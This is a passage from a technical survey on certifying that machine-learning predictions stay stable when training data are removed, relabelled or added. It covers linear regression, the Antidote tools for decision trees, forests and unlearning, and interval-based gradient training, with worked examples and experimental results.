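The weighted sum is $75,600. If one record may be wrong by up to $10,000, the prediction can move by 0.8 × $10,000 = $8,000. If two may be wrong, it can move by (0.8 + 0.5) × $10,000 = $13,000. With a tolerance of $10,000, the prediction is stable under one label change but not under two. For someone with three years of experience, all five weights are 0.2, so two wrong records can move the prediction by at most $4,000.

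Meyer and colleagues let each label have its own range of possible values and can keep some labels fixed. They compute how much each label could raise the prediction, add the k largest effects, and then do the same for decreases. Suppose the employees with one and four years of experience are women whose pay should have been up to $10,000 higher. Correcting the four-year record can raise the prediction by up to $5,000, but correcting the one-year record can lower it by up to $4,000, because higher pay at the start makes the line less steep. The prediction can therefore be anywhere from $71,600 to $80,600.

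For classification, the labels are −1 and +1, and the sign of ŷ decides the class. Changing a label reverses the sign of its contribution zᵢyᵢ. To flip a positive prediction, the attacker changes the labels with the largest contributions first, stopping once those contributions add up to more than half of ŷ. If the first two people in the table have label −1 and the other three have +1, the contributions are 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so ŷ is 2. The largest contribution is less than half of ŷ, but the two largest add up to 1.3, so the attacker needs to change two labels.

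This shortcut doesn't cover the removal of training points, which changes X and therefore the weights themselves.

### Dataset multiplicity on real data

Meyer and colleagues call it dataset multiplicity when several plausible versions of a dataset could lead to different predictions. They measured its effects on three classification tasks: whether a lender approved a mortgage, whether a person in Wisconsin earned over $50,000, and whether a handwritten digit was a 1 or a 7. The linear models were 61.9%, 76.5% and 98.9% accurate, respectively. The table shows the share of test inputs with stable predictions.

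| Labels that may be wrong | Mortgages | Income | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 88.1% | 81.4% | 96.3% |
| 1% | 61.3% | 50.7% | 84.4% |
| 2% | 33.7% | 23.3% | 60.8% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 13.1% |

Because the method is exact, every remaining prediction flips under at least one permitted set of label changes. Random errors would usually do less damage than these worst cases, since some would push the prediction up and others down. Meyer and colleagues suggest that future work should examine what proportion of the plausible datasets changes a prediction.

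They also predicted exact incomes and counted a prediction as stable if it could move by at most $2,000. When 1% of the income records could be wrong by up to $4,000 each, 91.2% of predictions were stable. Raising the possible error to $10,000 reduced this to 69.6%, and also raising the share of records that could be wrong to 2% reduced it to 3.6%. Doubling both the possible error and the tolerance would leave these percentages unchanged, because the shift in a prediction is proportional to the possible error.

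The experiments used ridge regression, a version of least squares that shrinks the coefficients by an amount set by λ. The weights become xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and the rest of the argument stays the same. The table above uses the most accurate λ for each task. A larger λ makes more predictions stable but the model somewhat less accurate.

Meyer and colleagues compared the stability of income predictions between demographic groups in five US states, first allowing any label to change. Men's predictions were more often stable than women's in every state except Wisconsin, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. Black people had a higher share of stable predictions than white people in Georgia and Louisiana, but a far lower share in Oregon. Meyer and colleagues suspect that the Oregon gap arises because only 1.4% of the people in that state's data are Black.

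They then restricted the label changes to reflect particular beliefs about bias. If the belief is that Black people or women are underpaid, only their labels can change, from low income to high. If the belief is that white people or men are overpaid, only their labels can change, from high to low. In Wisconsin, no prediction was stable when any 12% of the labels could change. When only the low-income labels of Black people could change, over 95% of predictions were stable, largely because so few people in the data are Black. When only the high-income labels of white people could change, over 60% were stable.

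Restricting the changes to Black people's labels improved stability modestly for Black people and enormously for white people. In the other versions too, the group whose labels could change gained less. This is probably because a person's prediction depends more on the labels of people with similar features. The choice of perturbation family therefore affects both how many predictions are stable and whose predictions they are. Meyer and colleagues call these scenarios toy examples because they reduce race and gender to two categories each and simplify how discrimination works.

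Sorting is also faster than a general optimisation solver, taking 2.5 seconds instead of 499 to check 100 income predictions. For large numbers of test inputs, Meyer and colleagues offer an even faster approximation. It computes the lowest and highest possible value of each coefficient once, then uses these intervals for every test input. Checking 10,000 predictions took 31 seconds with the approximation and 384 seconds with the exact method. But the approximation can miss stable predictions, because it allows combinations of extreme coefficients that may not occur together on any dataset. In one comparison with 2% of labels uncertain, the exact method found 80% of predictions stable, while the approximation certified none.

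### Learners that choose features or follow gradients

Counting works for nearest neighbours with a fixed K because removing a training point doesn't change the order of the others. For least squares, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and sorting works because changing a label doesn't change the weights. Many other learners have no such fixed order or weights.

A decision tree uses the training labels to choose which feature to split on and where. Suppose a split on income separates a bank's loan records slightly better than a split on debt. Removing a few records could reverse this, and the tree would then group applicants differently. As with a tuned K, the records responsible may be far from the test input. Meyer and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical even for decision trees.

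Linear regression has the same difficulty if the learner uses the labels to select features or choose λ. For any one choice, the prediction is still a weighted sum of the labels, but changing the labels can also change the weights. An attacker might do more damage by changing labels so that the learner selects different features than by changing the labels with the largest weights.

Sorting can still work for some models trained by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to a model's parameters. If the model is linear and the learner minimises squared error with fixed settings, each correction is linear in the labels, so the prediction after any number of steps is a weighted sum of the labels plus a constant that depends on the starting point. In an ordinary neural network, the correction from each training point depends nonlinearly on the current parameters, which depend on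 the labels used in earlier steps. Changing one label can therefore alter the effect of every other label later in training, so there is no fixed list of weights to sort.

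## Decision trees: training on a set of datasets at once

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is at most $40,000. To build the tree, the learner tries every available test on the training set, picks the one that separates the labels best, and splits the points into those that pass and those that fail. It repeats this within each group until it reaches a maximum depth or the group has only one label. A new input gets the majority label of the group it ends up in. This kind of learner is called greedy because it picks the best split at each step without checking whether another choice would lead to a better tree overall.

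To compare splits, the learner needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common one is Gini impurity,

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + …,

where pᵢ is the share of the group with label i. It is 0 for a group with a single label and 1/2 for an even mix of two. The score of a split is the size of each group times its impurity, added over the two groups, and the lowest score wins. With two labels, a group of w white and b black points contributes 2wb/(w + b).

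In the 13-point example, the points lie at 0 to 4 and at 7 to 14. Those at 0, 4 and 11 to 14 are black, and the rest are white. A dividing line at 10 puts seven white and two black points on one side and only black points on the other, so its score is 2 × 7 × 2/9, or about 3.1. A line at 11 scores 4.2 and loses. (Drews and colleagues print 3.2 for the line at 11, but their formula gives 4.2.)

A small change in the data can make the learner choose a different split, and every later split depends on that choice. Some newer learners search for the best whole tree instead of choosing each split greedily. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) describes these optimal trees as more stable than greedy ones but still unstable. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) reports that when 1% of the samples were removed from small datasets, trees that had scored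 well still did, but the best tree could be a different one. However, a stability proof only needs to show that a test input's label stays the same, and different trees can give it the same label.

### One path through the tree

Antidote, the tool by Drews and colleagues, tries to prove that a prediction is stable by using abstract interpretation. This technique runs a program on a compact description of many inputs at once and produces a result that covers every possible output. Antidote runs the tree learner this way on all the datasets that remain after removing up to n training points.

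A single test input follows only one path through a tree, so Antidote uses a version of the learner that builds only that path. This avoids the difficult task of describing every tree that could result. For the test input 5, the learner splits the data at 10, discards the four points above the split, and takes the majority label of the other nine. The full tree would give the same result, because the discarded points can't affect later splits on this path.

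From each dataset, the learner needs only the number of points with each label on each side of a split. Antidote can bound these counts for all the datasets together.

### Pairs and intervals

Antidote represents the possible training datasets with the pair (T, n), which stands for every dataset obtained by removing up to n points from T. This representation is exact at the start of training.

When the learner keeps only the points on one side of a split, Antidote replaces T with the points of T on that side. It leaves n unchanged unless fewer than n points remain, because all the missing points might come from this side. In the 13-point example with n = 2, the pair for the left side of the line at 10 has nine points, any two of which may be missing.

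Antidote then computes an interval for the share of each label. If c of the |T| points have a label, between c − n and c of them remain, out of a total between |T| − n and |T|. For the group of seven white and two black points, dividing the first interval by the second gives a white share of [5/9, 1]. The lower bound of 5/9 is too low, as explained earlier. A tighter rule is to use only groups with exactly n points missing, since the extremes occur there. Removing white points first gives the lowest white share and removing black points first gives the highest, so the interval becomes [5/7, 1]. Antidote's code uses this tighter rule.

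Antidote uses these shares to compute an interval for the impurity of each group, and then for the score of each split. It does this with interval arithmetic, in which the result of each operation contains every value the operands could produce. For instance, [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7].

### Keeping every split that might win

The learner picks the split with the lowest score, but the score intervals of several splits may overlap. Antidote finds U, the smallest of the intervals' upper bounds, and keeps every split whose lower bound is at most U. The learner can't pick a split with a lower bound above U on any dataset in the family, because the split whose upper bound is U always has a lower score.

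A split near the edge of the data may have only two points on one side. If both are removed, the split no longer divides the data, and the learner would ignore it. Antidote therefore computes U only from splits that divide every dataset in the family. If no split does, it keeps every split that divides at least one dataset, along with the possibility that the learner stops.

The 13-point example shows how loose the score intervals can be. As Drews and colleagues point out, the line at 10 remains a best split whichever two points are missing, but their score formulas don't prove this. For the line at 10, the white share on the left is [5/7, 1] and the black share is [0, 2/7], so interval arithmetic gives an impurity of [0, 4/7]. Multiplying by a size of [7, 9] gives a score between 0 and 5.14. The same calculation gives a lower bound of 1.71 for a line at 3. This is below 5.14, so Antidote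 must keep that line too. A tree with its line at 3 would put the test input 5 in a group with four white and five black points, so Antidote can't certify the white prediction.

The true scores are much further apart. Over all 92 datasets, the line at 10 scores at most 3.11 and the line at 3 scores at least 3.75. With exact ranges, only the lines at 8 to 12 would remain, and each of them predicts white at 5. The interval for the line at 10 is too wide partly because of how interval arithmetic handles impurity, which multiplies p by 1 − p. It combines the highest p with the highest 1 − p, although no dataset has both. On larger datasets, removing a few points changes the shares much less, so the intervals are narrower.

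### Joining the results

If several splits remain, each leaves the test input in a different group of training points, with its own pair. The simpler version of Antidote merges these pairs into one before it looks for the next split. Drews and colleagues call this operation a join and define it as

(T₁, n₁) ⊔ (T₂, n₂) = (T₁ ∪ T₂, max(|T₁ ∖ T₂| + n₂, |T₂ ∖ T₁| + n₁)).

The merged group contains all the points from both groups. Recovering a dataset that came from T₁ means removing the points found only in T₂ and then up to n₁ more, so the new budget must be at least |T₂ ∖ T₁| + n₁. For datasets that came from T₂, it must likewise be at least |T₁ ∖ T₂| + n₂.

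A join can lose a lot of information. In an example from the paper, the learner has already split at 10, one of the nine remaining points may be missing, and the next line could be at 3 or 4. For a test input at 4, a line at 4 leaves the points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a line at 3 leaves the points 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The union has nine points, and each group lacks four of them, so the new budget is 4 + 1 = 5. The two original pairs describe 12 datasets in total, but the joined pair describes 382 because it allows up to five of the nine points to be missing.

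Antidote also has to account for trees that stop growing early. The learner stops splitting a group when all its points have the same label, and removing points can cause this. With two removals, the group of seven white and two black points could lose both black points, so Antidote adds the case of seven white points with no removals left. It also continues with the original nine points and two removals allowed, since other datasets in the family still contain both labels.

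After repeating these steps up to the maximum depth, Antidote computes the share interval of each label in the final group. If one label's lower bound is above every other label's upper bound, the prediction is stable.

### Keeping the cases separate

A more precise version of Antidote keeps the pairs in a list instead of joining them. It processes each pair separately and certifies the prediction only if the same label wins in every case.

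For example, suppose two possible splits put the test input in groups that share no points. Each group has six white and four black points, and one point may be missing. White is the majority in both groups, by at least five to four. Joining the groups gives 12 white and 8 black points, of which 11 may be missing. One white and eight black points could then remain, so the simpler version can't certify the prediction.

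The drawback is that the number of cases can multiply at every level of the tree. If ten splits remain possible at each level, a tree of depth 3 could produce a thousand cases.

Even this version can fail to verify stable predictions, because a pair doesn't record which removals led to a split being chosen. Suppose the budget is ten removals, and the learner splits on debt only if ten particular loan records are missing. That split should leave no further removals, but Antidote still allows ten records to be missing from the chosen group, and they may be different ones.

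### Why the proof is sound

To see why Antidote never certifies an unstable prediction, take any dataset T' in the perturbation family and imagine running the ordinary learner on it. Drews and colleagues prove that at every step, the group of points the learner is working with is among those that Antidote's pair describes. This is true at the start, and each operation preserves it:

- **Filtering.** If T' lacks at most n points of T, then one side of T' lacks at most n points of the same side of T.
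- **Choosing a split.** Let φ be the split that wins on T', and let ψ be the split whose upper bound is U. The lower bound for φ is at most φ's score on T', which is at most ψ's score on T', which is at most U. So Antidote keeps φ.
- **Joining.** The joined pair describes every dataset that either original pair described, and usually others as well.

The final group for T' is therefore one of those Antidote analyzes. If one label's interval lies above all the others, that label has the majority in the group, whichever dataset T' is. If two splits have equal scores on T', Antidote keeps both, so the proof holds however the learner breaks the tie.

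The proof applies to a basic greedy learner with a fixed maximum depth. Many programs also prune the finished tree or choose the depth by cross-validation. In those programs, as with a tuned K in nearest neighbours, removing training points could change the prediction in ways the certificate doesn't cover.

### What Antidote certified

Drews and colleagues tested trees of depth 1 to 4 on five datasets: Iris, two sets of tumour records, and two versions of the MNIST ones and sevens. One version has the original grey pixels, which Antidote treats as real numbers, and the other rounds each pixel to black or white. For each test input, they started with n = 1 and doubled n as long as the proof succeeded. A run failed if the intervals were inconclusive, it took more than an hour, or it used up the computer's 160 GB of memory.

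On the grey digits, trees of depth 2 were 97.6% accurate. Antidote certified 38 of 100 test images against the removal of any 64 of the 13,007 training images, in an average of about 800 seconds each. In another case, Antidote took 90 seconds to prove that one image of a seven would keep its label if any 192 training images were removed.

The two versions of Antidote differ greatly in precision and cost. These results are for the black-and-white digits with trees of depth 3 and 64 removals:

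| Version | Certified, out of 100 | Average time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the cases | 15 | 0.7 s | 150 MB |
| Keeps the cases separate | 52 | 32 s | 1,650 MB |

The simpler version sometimes succeeds where the more precise one runs out of time. At depth 4 with 128 removals, it certified one image, while the more precise version timed out on every image tested. Drews and colleagues suggest a compromise that would join some cases and keep others separate.

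Deeper trees take much longer to verify. With separate cases and 64 removals on the black-and-white digits, the average time was 0.3 seconds at depth 1, 0.5 seconds at depth 2, 32 seconds at depth 3 and 933 seconds at depth 4. In a later version of the paper, Drews and colleagues name tree depth and the number of removals as the two main limits on the method. Increasing either makes the intervals looser and can increase the number of cases exponentially.

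Real-valued features also slow the proofs down. At depth 3, every run on the grey digits with separate cases timed out when just 0.05% of the training points could be missing, although the black-and-white version has just as many images and pixels. On one of the tumour datasets, which has only 456 training records but 30 real-valued features, a proof for 0.5% of the points took an average of 26 seconds, nearly as long as for the 13,007 black-and-white digits.

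One reason is that the learner places its dividing lines halfway between neighbouring values in the training data, so removing points creates new lines. If the data contain the values 3, 4 and 7, the possible lines are at 3.5 and 5.5, but without the 4 there would be one at 5. With n removals there can be about n + 1 times as many possible lines. Antidote avoids listing them all by treating all the possible lines between two neighbouring values as one split with an uncertain position. If the test input lies between the same two values, it might fall on either side of the split, so Antidote has to follow both branches.

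Antidote gives no answer on many inputs, and the experiments don't show how many of these predictions are unstable. Antidote doesn't search for training-data changes that flip a prediction. The nearest-neighbour program of Li and colleagues does, and it determined whether the prediction was stable in nearly every case.

Certification occasionally fails for a clear reason. On the Iris dataset, a tree of depth 1 can separate only one of the three species from the rest, which leaves the other two tied in the second group. Removing a single flower breaks the tie, so predictions in that group are unstable and no method could certify them. A second split separates the two species and makes predictions more stable.

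### Missing records and wrong labels

In their 2021 paper on biased data, Meyer and colleagues extended Antidote to other kinds of training-data changes. Their tool, Antidote-P, allows for missing records, wrong labels, and fake records. Users can combine these and give each its own budget.

Most of Antidote's procedure stays the same, but the intervals for label shares need new formulas. If c of the |T| points in a group have a given label, adding up to m points can change its share to anything from c/(|T| + m), if all the new points have other labels, to (c + m)/(|T| + m), if they all have this one. Changing up to l labels gives a range from (c − l)/|T| to (c + l)/|T|, as long as there are enough labels of each kind to change. For the group with seven white and two black points and a budget of two, the results are:

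| Change | White share |
|---|---|
| Up to two points removed | 5/7 to 1 |
| Up to two points added | 7/11 to 9/11 |
| Up to two labels changed | 5/9 to 1 |

White wins in each case. If the split stayed the same, white would keep its majority after up to four removals or four additions, but only up to two label changes, because each label change moves a vote from white to black.

Antidote-P can handle the infinite families of datasets that result from adding records, because a new record affects the tree only through its label and the side of each split it falls on. In the paper's formalization, the learner picks from a fixed list of splits, so a new record can change the learner's choice but can't add a split to the list.

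When users combine several kinds of change, Antidote-P applies additions first, then label changes, then removals. Meyer and colleagues prove that this order covers every dataset that any other order could produce. For example, a new record can have its label changed, which would be impossible if label changes came first. The tool has no separate setting for records with wrong features, but one addition and one removal together cover any change to a single record.

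Users can also restrict changes to part of the data. In the paper's example, an employer uses test scores to decide whom to hire, and the tree accepts people who score above 3. Four of the five people in the training data who scored above 3 were accepted. Suppose that up to one Black applicant may have been wrongly rejected. The one rejected person who scored above 3 is Black, so the true acceptance rate for that group is between 80% and 100%. No permitted correction changes the split, so the prediction for a new applicant with a score of 7 is stable.

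### Results on social data

Meyer and colleagues tested Antidote-P, keeping cases separate, on three datasets. The task in Adult Income (32,561 training records) is to predict whether a person has a high income. In COMPAS (4,629 records), it is to predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, and in Drug Consumption (1,262 records), it is to predict drug use. The trees had depth 2 for Adult Income and depth 1 for the others, because deeper trees were hardly more accurate. Their accuracy was 83% on Adult Income, 64% on COMPAS and 76% on Drug Consumption. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that Antidote-P certified when changes could affect up to the given share of the training data.

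| Dataset | Change | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Added records | 86.9 | 72.8 | 60.9 | out of memory |
| Adult Income | Changed labels | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | out of memory |
| COMPAS | Added records | 81.9 | 52.9 | 45.3 | 9.2 |
| COMPAS | Changed labels | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Drug Consumption | Added records | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| Drug Consumption | Changed labels | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |

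Some of the percentages drop suddenly, probably because a tree of depth 1 sorts all test inputs into just two groups. Once a group's majority is in doubt, Antidote-P can't certify any prediction in it.

Meyer and colleagues attribute the low figures for COMPAS to its best first split, which separates the labels less cleanly than in the other datasets. This can't be the whole explanation, because Adult Income has the cleanest first split of the three but lower figures than Drug Consumption. Adult Income's deeper tree may be one reason. On Drug Consumption, with 0.2% of labels allowed to change, the share of certified predictions fell from 94.5% at depth 1 to 55.9% at depth 2 and 4.5% at depth 3. Meyer and colleagues explain that the full budget of label changes applies in every branch, so if a split halves the data, changes to 0.1% of the whole dataset could all fall in one half and affect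 0.2% of it.

Antidote-P can certify more predictions when the assumptions about errors are more specific. On Adult Income, if the only possible errors were women wrongly labelled as having low incomes, it certified 71.0% of predictions at a budget of 0.4%, about twice as many as when any label could be wrong. On COMPAS, it certified 71.5% of predictions when 0.1% of labels could change, but only 52.9% when up to 0.1% of records could be missing and another 0.1% fake. Allowing both missing and fake records covers all of these label changes, but also allows new records with any features.

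These worst-case results are compatible with earlier theory suggesting that decision trees are robust to label errors. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) proves that many tree learners tolerate errors that are equally likely for every label, provided each group in the tree has many training points. Such errors largely cancel out, but a certificate must cover the case where all of them affect one group and favour the same label.

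The time and memory needed for certification depend heavily on the data. On Adult Income, certifying one prediction against label changes took 0.6 seconds and 0.01 GB of memory at a budget of 0.1%, but 5,200 seconds and 60 GB at 0.6%. Certification on the other datasets typically took less than a tenth of a second. Adult Income has about 22,100 distinct feature values, compared with 219 for Drug Consumption and 53 for COMPAS, and each value gives another possible split.

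### Differences between groups

On COMPAS, certification rates differed by race and gender. When up to 0.4% of labels could be wrong, Antidote-P certified the predictions for 50.4% of white women and 38.8% of white men, but for no Black people. The same first split is best for every group, but it separates the labels of white women more cleanly than those of Black people.

Since Antidote-P is incomplete, the gap could have come from loose intervals instead of the data. To check this, Meyer and colleagues took 100 test inputs, changed labels at random 10,000 times, and retrained the tree each time. With up to 3% of labels changed, they found changes that flipped the prediction for half of the Black women and 37% of the Black men, compared with 29% of the white women and 27% of the white men. This is evidence that predictions for Black people are less stable, although the groups within a sample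 of 100 are small.

At a budget of 1%, random search found flipping sets for 15 of the 100 inputs, and Antidote-P had certified 3.0% of the full test set, so the stability of roughly four in five predictions was still unknown. A more deliberate attack, such as the label-changing attack that *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) develops specifically for trees, might find more flipping sets.

The gap between groups also depends on which labels could be wrong. If the only possible errors were white people wrongly recorded as not having reoffended, the gap almost disappeared, and Black men had the highest certification rate. If the only possible errors were Black people wrongly recorded as having reoffended, about half of each group had certified predictions at a budget of 0.4%. But at budgets of 1.1% and above, the rates were 32.9% for white people and zero for Black people. Meyer and colleagues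 say they don't know whether this last difference comes from the data or from the over-approximation.

### Forests and boosted trees

People often combine many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the data and combines their votes. Boosting trains trees one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs.

Extending Antidote to these learners is difficult. In a random forest, one training point can appear in the samples for many trees, and several times in a single sample. If the samples were fixed in advance, one could verify each tree separately and certify the forest when a majority of trees provably vote for the same label. This would be sound but probably loose, since it would allow the worst removals to differ from tree to tree. Boosting is harder still, because changing one tree alters the errors that all later trees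 learn to correct. Any looseness in the first tree's intervals would carry over to the next tree and grow with each later one.

Much of the research on verifying tree ensembles examines whether small changes to the test input, rather than the training data, can flip a trained model's prediction. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) presents CARVE-GBM, a tool that can check an input in less than a second even as the number of trees grows. For random forests, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) finds that verification time rises exponentially, or as a large polynomial, with both the depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees made verification between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster. Verifying stability under changes to the training data is likely to be harder because the trees themselves can change.

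Research on machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of deleted records from a model, is closer to the problem. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes DaRE forests, a method that Brophy and Lowd published in 2021. Each tree stores the counts needed to rescore its splits. When someone deletes a record, the forest updates these counts and rebuilds only the parts where a different split now scores best. The result is equivalent to retraining without the record, so the method could make leave-one-out retraining much faster. But it handles one dataset at a time, and checking every way to remove up to ten records would still require far too many updates.

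HedgeCut, another unlearning method, resembles Antidote in how it handles uncertain splits. According to *Machine Unlearning* (2023), it marks a split as robust if removing a few samples wouldn't change it. For the other splits, it prepares alternative subtrees in advance and switches to one when necessary. *SecureCut* (2023) applies a similar idea to boosted trees, designing them so that small deletions may require adjusting a split's threshold but not changing its feature.

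Robust splits could also simplify stability proofs. If every split on a test input's path survives any n removals, the input always ends up in the same group, and it is enough to check that the group's majority label can't change. This check takes one subtraction, as with the learner that always predicts the majority label. HedgeCut and SecureCut use robust splits to update models quickly, but a certificate would also need a proof that the splits survive every set of n removals.

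Other work measures how well forests withstand poisoning but proves nothing about individual predictions. *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022), for example, trains several forests on the poisoned data, combines them into a larger ensemble, and compares the accuracy of ensembles of different sizes.

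## Gradient descent: bounding every reachable parameter

Antidote verifies a decision tree by tracking which training points could be in each group, but a neural network has no such groups. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical parameters, and a change to one training point can affect all of them. Each adjustment is arithmetic, which a computer can also carry out on intervals. Sosnin and colleagues' Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) does this for a whole training run. It computes an interval for each parameter that contains every value the parameter could have reached on any dataset in the perturbation family.

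### Replacing datasets with parameters

Gradient descent needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on a training point. In each step, the learner takes a batch of b points and computes each point's gradient, the rate at which the loss on that point rises as each parameter increases. It then moves the parameters θ in the opposite direction to the average gradient:

θ_new = θ − α(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b)/b.

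The learning rate α sets the size of the step. One pass through all the batches is an epoch.

Let L(T') stand for the parameters that result from training on T', and let Θ be any set that contains L(T') for every T' in the perturbation family Δ(T). Let J(θ) measure the harm done to a prediction, for example a rival class's score on the test input minus the predicted class's score. Then

max over T' in Δ(T) of J(L(T')) ≤ max over θ in Θ of J(θ).

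This holds because the parameters from the most harmful dataset are in Θ, so the maximum over Θ is at least as large. If the right-hand side is negative for every rival class, the prediction is stable. AGT is therefore sound, but it is incomplete because Θ usually also contains parameters that no dataset produces.

The left-hand side requires searching an enormous number of datasets. On the right-hand side, Θ is a box described by two numbers per parameter, its lowest and highest values. To check a test input, AGT runs the network once on these intervals and compares the resulting score ranges. The prediction is stable if the predicted class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score.

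Θ doesn't depend on the test input, so one training run can be reused for every future prediction, whereas Antidote has to start again for each input. But each budget n needs its own run, so finding certified radii takes several runs. The method also works with other gradient-based optimisers, such as Adam, as its forerunner *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes.

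### Intervals through one training step

Suppose a network has one hidden neuron. It multiplies the input x by a weight w, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies that by a second weight v to get its prediction. After a few training steps, w lies in [0.4, 0.6] and v in [1, 1.2], and the next training point has x = 2 and label 1.

AGT first works forward through the network. The hidden neuron's output h = 2w lies in [0.8, 1.2], so the prediction vh lies in [0.8, 1.44].

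It then works backward to the gradients. For squared-error loss, the derivative with respect to the prediction is 2(vh − 1), which lies in [−0.4, 0.88]. The gradient for v is this derivative times h, and interval multiplication gives [−0.48, 1.056]. The gradient for w is the derivative times v times x, which gives [−0.96, 2.112].

The lower bound of −0.48 can't be reached, because it multiplies a derivative of −0.4, which occurs only when h is 0.8, by an h of 1.2. The true minimum is −0.32. AGT loses more precision if a hidden neuron's input could be positive or negative, because its bounds must then cover both the case where the neuron is on and the case where it is off.

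If an attacker can also shift the features or labels of training points, AGT replaces x and the label with intervals too. It repeats the calculation for every point in the batch and bounds the average gradient. Each parameter's new lower bound is the old one minus α times the highest possible average gradient, and its new upper bound is the old one minus α times the lowest.

### Combining the gradients of a batch

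The bounds on the average gradient depend on the perturbation family. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the first batch has five points with gradients 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. On the full data, the average is 4 and the new value is 0.6. If one point may be missing, the average ranges from (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 without the 10 to (2 + 3 + 4 + 10)/4 = 4.75 without the 1. The new value therefore lies in [0.525, 0.75].

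From the second step on, each gradient is itself an interval, and the general rules are as follows.

| Change to the batch | Lowest average gradient | Highest average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Up to n points removed | Mean of the b − n smallest lower bounds | Mean of the b − n largest upper bounds |
| Up to n points replaced | (Sum of the b − n smallest lower bounds − nκ)/b | (Sum of the b − n largest upper bounds + nκ)/b |
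| Up to n points shifted slightly | (Sum of all lower bounds − the n largest possible decreases)/b | (Sum of all upper bounds + the n largest possible increases)/b |

The rule for replacement needs a limit κ because a new point could have an arbitrarily large gradient. The learner has to clip its gradients, changing entries above κ to κ and entries below −κ to −κ. With κ = 5, the gradients in the example become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Replacing the 5 with −5 gives the lowest average, 1, and replacing the 1 with another 5 gives the highest, 3.8, so the new parameter lies in [0.62, 0.9]. If a point were removed instead of replaced, with the same clipping, the parameter would lie in [0.65, 0.75].

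Clipping is part of the learner, so the certificate doesn't apply to a model trained without it. A low κ makes the intervals narrower but also limits how much the model can learn from unusual points.

For small shifts, AGT computes two gradient intervals for each point, one with the original features and label and one that allows every permitted shift. The differences between their upper ends and between their lower ends give the possible increase and decrease, respectively. If one shifted point can change the sum in the example by at most 2, the average lies between 18/5 and 22/5, and the new parameter lies in [0.56, 0.64].

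### Why the intervals are too wide

AGT applies these rules to each parameter separately, so the missing training point can differ from one parameter to the next. Suppose the example has a second parameter that also starts at 1.0, and the same five points have gradients 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for it. Its interval is again [0.525, 0.75]. The first parameter reaches 0.75 only if the fifth point is missing, and the second only if the first point is missing, so they can't both be 0.75 when only one point is removed.

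Across the six possible datasets, the sum of the two parameters is always between 1.15 and 1.275, while the intervals allow anything from 1.05 to 1.5. If the model predicts "repaid" whenever the sum is below 1.3, the prediction is stable after this step, but AGT can't certify it. A real network has thousands of parameters or more, each with its own worst-case set of missing points.

The error also accumulates from step to step. Suppose the loss is (θ − 3)²/2, so the gradient is θ − 3, and θ lies in [1.0, 1.2]. With a learning rate of 0.1, a run at 1.0 moves to 1.2 and a run at 1.2 moves to 1.38. The gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.18 because both runs are moving toward the same optimum at 3. Interval arithmetic treats the θ in the gradient as unrelated to the θ being updated, so it gives [1.18, 1.4], which is 0.22 wide. After 50 such steps with no further changes to the data, the true gap would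 be about 0.001, but the interval would be about 23 wide.

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) describes this problem for a similar interval method. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so the parameter intervals can never get narrower. The paper also shows that the intervals can start to diverge once they contain the optimum. Until then, every gradient in the interval points towards the optimum, but after that the gradient could have either sign, so the bounds may move away on both sides.

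Training for fewer epochs gives the error fewer steps in which to grow. Larger batches reduce both the number of steps per epoch and the effect of each altered point on the average gradient. If the batch in the example contained 100 copies of each point, removing one of the 500 would leave the average gradient between 3.988 and 4.006, a range about 125 times narrower than with five points.

Tighter bounds are possible but take much longer to compute. On one dataset of 128 points, an exact integer program took 54 minutes. AGT took 2 seconds, but the total width of its intervals was 22 times that of the exact bounds.

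### What the certificate covers

Like other fixed-seed certificates, AGT's covers only one choice of initial parameters, data order and hyperparameters, used for every dataset in the family.

An ordinary retraining may not meet these conditions. If a bank deletes one record and reruns its training program with the same seed, the program may well shuffle the shorter list differently, which puts the remaining records in different batches. The certificate covers only a retraining that keeps every other record in its original batch and leaves a gap where the deleted one was. This matters for one use that Sosnin and colleagues suggest, which is to let a company keep its model online while up to n deletion requests accumulate, provided it has a certificate for every prediction it gives out. The difficulty largely disappears if every batch contains the whole dataset.

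AGT allows up to n changes in each batch, because tracking a budget shared across batches would be much harder. With 100 batches and n = 20, the intervals cover some datasets with 2,000 altered points, but not every dataset with 21, since all 21 could be in the same batch. A guarantee that covers changes anywhere in the dataset therefore holds only for up to n changes in total.

If an attacker doesn't know the order of the data, Sosnin and colleagues suggest using statistics to cover more changes. Suppose 500 altered points fall at random into 100 equal batches, and the learner makes one pass through them. The chance that any batch gets more than 20 altered points is less than one in 100,000, so a certificate that allows up to 20 per batch (n = 20) would almost certainly hold.

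### What AGT certified

Interval operations take up to about four times as much computation as ordinary ones, but AGT typically less than doubled the training time in Sosnin and colleagues' experiments. They tested it on small models and on the last layers of larger ones.

| Task | Dataset size | What the learner trained | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (points in two crescents) | 3,000 | Logistic regression | 3,000 | 10 |
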